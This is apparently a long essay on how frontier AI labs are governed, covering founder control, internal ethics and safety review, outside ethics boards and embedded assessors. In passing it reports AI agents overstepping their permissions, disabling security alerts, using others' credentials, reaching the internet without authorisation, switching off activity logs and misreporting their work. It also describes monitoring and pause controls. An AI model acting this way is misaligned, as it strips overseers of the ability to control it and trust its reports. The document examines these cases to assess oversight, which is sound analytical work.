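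Insulating founders from investors can also make a company less careful. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Some investors were asking for more caution, and the founder had the votes to ignore them. Investors who own shares in thousands of companies may also have good reason to fear an AI accident that damages the whole economy. The argument for insulating a company from investors is therefore stronger when power goes to people with no stake in the company, as it does with the trust, than when it goes to the founders who run it.

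Investors seem willing to accept the arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of the most sought-after companies can demand the most control. Share prices also don't measure how safely a company behaves.

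### Who supervises the trustees?

Critics of the trust object that its members answer to nobody. They choose their own successors, and neither the public nor outside investors can vote them out. A few days before the IPO filing, a Wall Street Journal article, carried by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque and noted that its terms were still undisclosed. loops found that the charter refers to another unpublished document, a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Without these documents, outsiders could not tell how free the trustees were.

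The trustees have some legal obligations, but few people can enforce them. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries who could sue. Its agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but these are the parties the trust is supposed to restrain. Somebody harmed by a model could not sue the trustees for failing to elect a competent board. At OpenAI, by contrast, California's attorney general must at least receive notice before the Foundation materially changes its safety committee's authority.

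Defenders can reply that a power to dismiss trustees for neglecting their job could also be used to punish them for doing it well. Investors could dismiss trustees whose directors kept delaying releases, and a government could dismiss trustees who supported refusing a military contract. That is a good reason not to let either group remove trustees at will, but it does not justify keeping the trust's agreements secret or letting the trustees choose all five members. An outside body, such as a national academy of sciences, could nominate one of the five without gaining control over the other four.

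The founders are harder to defend as supervisors, because they include the people who most need supervision. Anthropic spreads the controlling vote among seven people, whereas Meta gives it to one. That helps, because a chief executive who must persuade three colleagues has to explain the decision to them. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is sound than agreement among seven strangers would be.

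The founders' control will end eventually. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which both the founders' share and the employees' shares disappear, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, but the founders and employees would presumably lose their means of overruling it. The trustees would then have more power, and fewer people could correct them. Anthropic has until the fifth founder leaves to decide who else should be able to hold the trustees to account.

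## How a system is reviewed inside the lab

Trustees and directors usually judge a model from documents that the lab's staff have written. By the time a release reaches them, employees have chosen the tests, interpreted the results and recommended a decision, so a board that asks few questions is in practice approving its staff's review.

Labs carry out two kinds of review. In an ethics review, reviewers examine a project against a set of principles, ideally before the work begins, and can consider whether anyone should do the work at all. In a safety review, they examine a particular model, usually when it is nearly finished, to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need more safeguards. Ethics review is much older, and universities give their reviewers more power than AI labs usually do.

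### The research ethics committee

Universities and hospitals use research ethics committees to protect people who take part in experiments. In the United States these committees are called institutional review boards, and a federal regulation, the Common Rule, sets out their powers. A board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Researchers send the board their plan before they recruit anyone. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse it, and it can suspend a study already under way. The institution's managers may stop a study the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has refused.

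Most AI work never goes to a research ethics committee. The Common Rule applies mainly to research that the federal government funds or conducts, and the labs fund their own. The rule also protects only "human subjects", roughly living people whom the researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A team that trains a model on public web pages generally has no human subjects.

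Even when a committee reviews an AI study, under the regulation it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Suppose a study tests whether a chatbot can change how 30 volunteers vote. The committee would check that the volunteers had consented and could withdraw. It would not be expected to consider what a political party might do with the chatbot afterwards, which is the main reason to worry about the study.

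Private companies can run some experiments on people without the ethics approval that a university psychologist would normally need, even for a study of 50 people. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether seeing fewer cheerful or gloomy posts changed what they wrote themselves. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's ethics committee decided that it did not need to review it, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal that published the results in 2014 later printed an expression of concern about consent, while noting that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects.

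### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that researchers at Stanford University designed for the risks these committees leave out. Applicants to the university's main AI grant programme had to write a statement of their project's risks to society and what they would do about them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines read the statement and discussed it with the applicants. The programme released no money until the team had completed the process.

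Suppose a team wants to predict which hospital patients will miss their appointments. A panel member asks what the hospital will do with the predictions. If it double-books the patients most likely to miss appointments, those who do come will wait longest, and many of them will be people with insecure jobs or no car. The team could then agree to use the predictions only for sending reminders. This restriction would be much easier to arrange before the project begins than after a hospital has bought the system for scheduling.

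The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the share of all such researchers who would report that influence could plausibly be between 37% and 77%.

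Those figures measure what researchers thought of the review and whether it changed their plans, not whether it prevented any harm. A review that everyone is happy to repeat may also not be very demanding. Still, influencing more than half of the projects is a respectable result for a panel that mostly asked questions.

A lab could copy the design by withholding computing power instead of grant money. A team would not receive computing power for a large training run until it had discussed the risks with a panel. But the executives who want the training run also control the computing budget, and they could exempt a project that was running late. The panel would also be reviewing the lab's main source of income, whereas Stanford's panel did not have to review the university's.

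### Review councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has two internal councils instead of the independent board its founders wanted. According to the company's 2025 description, the Responsibility and Safety Council assessed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its head of responsibility, chaired that council. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from more powerful future systems.

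DeepMind's best-documented ethics review concerned AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The lab consulted more than 30 outside experts, including specialists in biosecurity and bioethics, before deciding how to release it. In 2021 it published the software and a free database of predictions. The consultation was thorough by industry standards, but DeepMind had little revenue at stake, and its scientists had good reason to want their work used.

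The councils also depend on principles that they do not control. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. After that, a council member who thought a military project was wrong could no longer cite those pledges and would have had to persuade colleagues with a more general argument. Those colleagues were senior employees of the company that had just dropped the pledges.

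Microsoft reviews particular uses of its AI as well as the systems themselves. Its staff must report any "sensitive use", which the company defines as one that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A central office then advises the team and can attach conditions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) reports more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023.

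Microsoft has sometimes turned down business on such grounds. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said it had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. The company had concluded that the system would make more mistakes with women and minorities and lead police to hold more innocent people from those groups for questioning.

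Reviewers at a software company often can't see what customers do after the sale. In May 2025 Microsoft said an internal review, which relied partly on what the customer told the company, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and in September Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services.

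### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

Safety reviewers work largely from test results, so a lab can write down their procedure in more detail. OpenAI did so in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Before a release, staff run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company.

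The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for deeper testing, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

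When the group has to take a position, the chair decides it. If six of seven members objected to a release and the chair did not, the group could apparently still formally recommend going ahead. The chair and members serve one-year terms that only the company's leadership can renew, so a member who expects to object frequently has reason to wonder whether they will be reappointed.

The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the group taking part. Under the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

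OpenAI lets its chief executive bypass the group of safety advisers at any time and for any reason. It has a reasonable case for preventing the advisers from holding up a decision indefinitely. Suppose criminals find a way round the safeguards of a model that is already on sale, and the repair requires a new version. If the advisers argue for three weeks about whether the new version is safe, the faulty one stays in use for those three weeks. But a deadline would have been enough to end the argument. The chief executive could wait ten days for the group's view, or two in an emergency, and then act.

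OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so a chief executive who ignored a clear warning would have to expect colleagues to find out. That could restrain the executive at a company whose staff once forced the return of a dismissed chief executive, but only if the group gives a clear warning.

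This process could fail to address a problem like the one in the invented Heron model, which switched off its activity log in 3 of 40 trials. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misbehaving model only if the model rates High or Critical in one of the three areas. If Heron rates just below High in all three, the group can recommend taking no further action, and the three trials may appear only as a remark in the Capabilities Report. If Heron rates High for cyberattack, staff have to explain what would stop it from escaping oversight. Even if the group then supported the testers' request for six more weeks, the chief executive could keep the launch date.

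OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. The company raised the possibility on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It was still using the existing framework, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had described it in August as rewriting its whole rulebook.

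OpenAI (2026) called the older document the foundation of its approach and kept it in place when the Frontier Governance Framework came out in May 2026. In November 2026 it was still rating new models by the old High and Critical thresholds. The new framework added a useful requirement that staff write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. If they do this honestly, a later reviewer can check whether those conditions have come about.

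### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind divide the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final say with the chief executive, so the officer can presumably hold up a release by withholding approval, which OpenAI's advisers cannot do. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its seven co-founders. A founder can refuse the chief executive with less fear of dismissal than an ordinary employee, but also has a fortune in company stock, which makes the officer's approval less independent than the title suggests.

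Google DeepMind's framework relies on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under the September 2025 version of the framework, a model that has reached one of the lab's critical capability levels needs such an argument before general release, and a governance body has to find it adequate. That sounds stronger than OpenAI's procedure, because the reviewers approve the release rather than only advise on it.

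However, outsiders can't easily tell who these reviewers are in a given case. A forum summary, *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), quotes the rule that models that set off an early warning need approval from bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" a Google-wide compliance council. That wording would let Google choose which council to ask. The councils also consist largely of executives, so management collectively checks its own work.

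| Lab | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, appointed by leadership | Chief executive or a delegate | The board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Staff, then the two people who decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, with advice from the trust |
| Google DeepMind | One or more internal councils | A governance body, on the safety case | Alphabet's chief executive and board |

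In all three labs, someone who objects on safety grounds can influence the decision without anyone outside the lab knowing. The public sees the process only when a lab announces the result.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned follow-up to the model it had rated Critical. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task or on how it described its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

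Jain also described a trade-off. Users want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 was better at this than earlier models. But a persistent model may get past the obstacle in a way nobody has allowed. A lazy model asked to repair a database it has no permission to edit gives up too early, while an overpersistent one finds a colleague's password, makes the repair and reports that everything went smoothly.

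The Associated Press (2026) attributed the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, which suggests that the warning came from staff rather than leadership. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay, whether Altman or a delegate made the decision, or whether the board's safety committee was involved. The researchers may have persuaded a reluctant Altman, which would be good evidence that internal review works. But he may equally have decided before the group met, in which case the delay would show only that he was cautious on this occasion.

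It is hard to tell who made such a decision from who speaks about it publicly. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, briefed reporters. In September, the head of safety systems spoke. Under the framework, all three could have advised, and any of them could have been the chief executive's delegate.

It is also unclear which standard the model failed. The framework's three tracked areas don't include staying within scope or reporting honestly, though both are relevant to the safeguards that a Critical model needs. Jain called the bar for safety and alignment "extremely high", but nobody outside the company can check that because the bar isn't published. Because it is unwritten, OpenAI was able to stop a model that its formal thresholds might have allowed, but the company could also lower the bar for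 the next model without anyone noticing.

OpenAI deserves credit for withholding a finished model, which costs money, but the circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after its agents had exceeded their instructions and one had gained unauthorised access to the internet. The announcement came a day before its conference for software developers and a White House meeting on AI, so a launch that week would have looked reckless. Customers also dislike paying for an agent that oversteps its permissions and misreports what it did. Since safety and commercial interest both favoured waiting, the case is little evidence of what the reviewers could achieve when the two conflict.

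OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the company's published assessment, reports that the new model performed similarly to the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This fault is similar to one of the two for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was far worse, or perhaps reviewers decided they could accept this fault once they had dealt with the other. To find out, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the reviewers' reasons for treating them differently.

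### Who does the testing at OpenAI?

The quality of a review depends on the staff who prepare it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report and quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

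In both accounts, separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risk, but the accounts differ on whether these staff still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety, had left in July when OpenAI merged safety into its research organisation.

The best argument for spreading out the work is that specialists need to be near the engineers. As TNW acknowledged, a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. If an engineer changes how a model stores its passwords, a security specialist at the next desk can object the same day, whereas a separate team may learn of it from a report three weeks later. Many security departments have reorganised for this reason.

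Critics reply that no one team now looks at all the risks together, and that the people who assess a product work too closely with those who want to ship it. Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety groups, one for controlling superhuman AI and one for AGI readiness. In November California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim, but the suit, like the Musk case, may produce evidence about who made which decisions.

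The Preparedness Framework gives a good reason to review the risks together. It warns that a model skilled at both hacking and working alone for long periods could evade OpenAI's monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. A cyber specialist might correctly rate the model's hacking as no worse than last year's, while a biology specialist correctly reports that the biological safeguards still work, provided that the monitoring does. Someone has to notice that the biology assessment depends on the cyber one.

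Jain could be that person, since all three leaders now report to the same head of safety. OpenAI's record since the change also counts somewhat in its favour, because it paused training in September and withheld a model. Those decisions show that someone could still stop work, but not whether the old team would have done so sooner or whether the specialists are free to disagree with the product teams around them.

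OpenAI's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, left during the same period. TNW reported the departure without giving a reason, so it would be wrong to call it a protest. It may also have changed less than it appears to, because the Preparedness Framework did not require anyone to consult an ethics lead before a release and covers only harm on a huge scale. Questions about advertising to lonely users or selling to police forces would have gone to other parts of the company, under policies with no comparable published decision process. If a lab wants its head of ethics to influence decisions, it needs to say which ones must wait for that person's view and who must respond to it.

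### Review before staff use a model

Refusing to release a model does not stop employees from using it. In November 2026, after Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about unreleased systems, an Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A model inside the company may have access to source code, private messages and the computers that train its successors, access that few customers would give it.

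*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposed a separate structure for governing a lab's internal use of a new model. A technical team would control and monitor how staff use the model, and a board would oversee the team's decisions. The separation matters because the lab's researchers want the newest model as soon as possible, since it makes them faster, and they are often the same people whom management asks whether it is safe.

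OpenAI's 2025 framework covered internal use only in part. It applied to agents deployed only inside the company if they were a substantial advance in capability. It also required a model rated High for cyberattack to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The 2026 governance framework, written to satisfy regulators, is narrower on internal use. OpenAI applies it to models used inside the company "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

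Problems in internal use can look trivial at first. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled the alerts. Its interpretation was almost reasonable, but its supervisors could no longer see some warnings. Automated auditors looking for such behaviour have also found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. A reviewer who only checks scores for bioweapons and hacking will miss these problems.

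After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI changed how it responds when a monitor flags suspicious activity. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, responders had looked at suspicious activity and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Under the new rule, an engineer on duty at night does not have to persuade a senior researcher before pausing the activity.

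Staff can carry out such a pause quickly with a software system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that every research task has its own identifier, and that the program running the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces more output. Once someone stops a task, the model loses that permission and stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the research models it covers stop too. A monitoring model can also stop a task without waiting for a person.

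Each task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training and argues that labs should require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Safety cases are also limited as a form of supervision because the team that wants to go ahead normally writes them. The reviewer therefore needs enough time and expertise to look for what the team left out.

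In its November 2026 account, OpenAI described these measures alongside the safety review it requires between stages. A model still in research has no live internet access, but once it is deployed internally, staff can connect it to the internet, Slack, code and the company's own systems. According to a summary by the Chinese news site IThome, OpenAI then relies more heavily on the model's alignment, automatic blocks and live monitoring. The review before internal deployment may therefore matter more than the one before public release, because it comes just as OpenAI starts to remove the physical barriers.

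The account is less precise about who conducts that review. The Safety Advisory Group may examine a model before it moves on, but OpenAI does not always require this. Much of the work Apollo proposed for a technical team now exists in some form. The closest thing to the proposed board is the Safety and Security Committee, but its members are part-time and can hardly approve each new use of a model by staff.

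OpenAI has also explained much more about how it stops a model than how it decides to restart one. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a faulty network setting to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor detected it, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI has described those technical changes but has not named the person or body that judged them sufficient.

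## Outsiders as supervisors: ethics boards and embedded assessors

Outsiders have no product to ship and usually own no stock that would fall if a release were late. Companies have used two main kinds of outside supervisor. An ethics board is a standing group, usually with outside members, that advises on or decides ethical questions about a company's products. An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside a lab with access to some of what its staff can see. Technology companies set up several well-known ethics boards between 2016 and 2020, and most did not last. The leading AI labs began bringing in teams of embedded assessors in autumn 2026.

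### Five choices in designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues break the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process, and resources. A company can weaken a board through any one of these, even if the other four are strong.

The board's responsibilities determine which decisions reach it. It could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help with risk assessments, check how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. A board that advises the directors can object to things no release review would cover, such as a new investor who will press for faster profits, but its influence depends on whether the directors listen. A board that oversees releases has more direct influence. It could tell the company to keep a powerful model on its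 own servers, where the company can check who its customers are and cut them off, instead of publishing the model for anyone to copy. Helping with risk assessments can backfire, because the lab's testers may test less carefully if they assume the board will catch what they miss, and a part-time board won't catch much.

An ethics board can be a committee inside the company or a separate organisation, such as a nonprofit, working under contract. A chief executive can quickly close an internal committee, but the company can remove a separate organisation only by breaking the contract or waiting for it to expire. The contract can also guarantee the board's funding and its right to see documents. However, people outside the company are less likely to hear what is worrying the engineers.

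Schuett and colleagues doubt that most members of an ethics board would have the specialised skills to review a company's risk management, or that part-time members could give it enough time. It also matters who can remove board members or renew their terms, as it does for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

An ethics board's decisions can be binding or only advisory, but if they are binding, it has to make them quickly. If the board meets four times a year and a model is ready a week after the March meeting, the company must either wait until June or find a way round the board. Either kind of board needs a budget to commission its own audit or pay experts to try to break a model's safeguards. Otherwise it has to rely on tests chosen by the people it is supposed to restrain.

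### Four boards and how they fared

DeepMind's health business had one of the earliest outside panels. In 2016 the lab appointed independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, mainly on an app called Streams that warned doctors of kidney injuries. The unpaid reviewers could question staff, hire outside experts and publish an annual report. They hired specialists to test the security of DeepMind's systems, and in 2018 they warned that the company could gain too much power over the hospitals that depended on it.

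The panel could see a good deal and criticise DeepMind publicly, but it could not bind the company. In November 2018 Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. There is no good evidence that Google wanted to punish the reviewers. The reorganisation was enough to end the panel because nothing obliged Google to keep it.

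Google cancelled its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council little more than a week after announcing it in March 2019, before the council had reviewed anything. The eight members were due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member had withdrawn. A council with a wide range of political views will nearly always include someone many employees dislike, so Google could have prepared for the protest by consulting staff before it published the names.

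Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a board that advised it on AI and policing. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers for use in schools. A few weeks earlier, most of the board had advised against even a small police trial of such drones. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon did not consult the board before the announcement, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

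Axon paused the project as the members left, so their resignation probably achieved more than another recommendation would have, but a board can't use that form of pressure twice. Axon later set up a new council, which comments on a limited number of products.

Meta's Oversight Board has outlasted the other three and is the only one of the four with binding power. Since 2020 it has decided whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta has to carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board, so it could not cut off that money after a ruling it disliked. In 2021 the board upheld Donald Trump's suspension but ruled that Meta could not leave it open-ended. Meta then limited the suspension to two years.

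The board has much less power over Meta's general rules. It can only recommend changes, and Meta must respond. It also relies on Meta for information, and in 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, and the board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. If an AI lab copied this design, its board could rule that a chatbot should not have given a particular answer, but it could not stop the lab from releasing the chatbot.

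### Would outsiders only serve their own reputations?

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, reportedly objected to outside oversight, arguing that outsiders given a platform will use it to serve their own reputations. The worry is reasonable. A panel member may get much more attention for denouncing a release than for approving one, and so might object too often or take an objection to the newspapers before raising it with the company.

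However, the company may need criticism, because its executives already have strong reasons to release a model. An outsider who gains from finding faults may correct the balance. An expert's reputation also depends on being right. A virologist who raises a false alarm about a model will lose standing with other virologists if they can see the evidence. If the company keeps the evidence secret, nobody can tell a careful critic from an attention-seeker, and Brin's worry becomes more serious.

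The terms of appointment can also change what outsiders gain from serving. A company could pay members a fixed fee for a single four-year term, so that they couldn't win another through flattery or publicity. It could require them to put objections in writing and give management two weeks to answer before anyone publishes them. It could bar them from working for or investing in a rival for a year or two after they leave. Such a rule would have been useful when DeepMind showed its plans to two people who later backed OpenAI.

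The four boards provide little support for Brin's prediction. The DeepMind reviewers used their platform to publish long annual reports, employees started the protest at Google, and Axon's members left only after the company ignored them. The opposite problem may be more common. A little-known academic can gain a lot of prestige from advising a famous company, and may keep quiet to stay on the panel.

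### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Members of an ethics board usually see only what the company puts in their briefing papers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier lab to let outsiders see much more by giving evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. On 12 September Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI.

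Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave the access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce are also evaluation groups, while Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

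| Assessor | What it can examine | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evidence for four claims about whether models subvert their developers | Four months | Redaction of confidential information; special rules for what staff say |
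| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase on that run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results on models that are only used internally |

Goodfire, by contrast, analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a weak form of supervision.

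At Anthropic, the METR team has company laptops, desks and internal tools, and employees may talk to its members as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because the evaluators may also work for competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it will generally try to share even architectural details when the question is important enough. The team also can't share what it learns with METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six evaluators can't easily ask their METR colleagues for a second opinion.

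OpenAI decides more of what its assessors see. Transluce can ask for further access during its six weeks and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

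Another clause restricts how Apollo can use those interviews. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two days in May. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The clause keeps rumors out of a public report. But the assessors may struggle to confirm the engineer's story independently, because the monitor would have recorded nothing while it was off.

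Neither lab can veto a report outright. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in the agreed categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. Anthropic gives less trusted evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that checks biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI can request redactions and publication delays. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense if the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but it is harder to defend if the model goes on sale before customers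 learn about the fault.

These are better terms than OpenAI offered a year earlier. The contracts quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI also offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined. In the 2026 pilot, Transluce accepts no payment and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (2026).

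The labs also control how long the assessors stay. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer study in early 2027 that would also examine how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details. An assessor who hopes for a second, more revealing study has some reason to be tactful in the first. METR's stay at Anthropic has no announced end date, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the biggest banks, but those banks cannot remove their examiners.

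Dismissing METR would damage Anthropic's reputation, because the public would hear about it and assume the worst. That risk probably protects METR from being dismissed over one unwelcome report. It would protect METR much less if Anthropic reduced METR's access gradually, or if the public had lost interest.

### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce accepted the terms but wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed.

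Unlike employees, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages or talk freely to whoever they like. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their blind spots. An employee worried about a model is also unlikely to raise the concern if management will hear about the conversation first.

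Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had approved many of the assessors individually and set different terms for each organisation. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to vet people who will handle its most sensitive systems, and Transluce describes the vetting as a check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company that approves each assessor could also reject the most inconvenient one and cite security as the reason.

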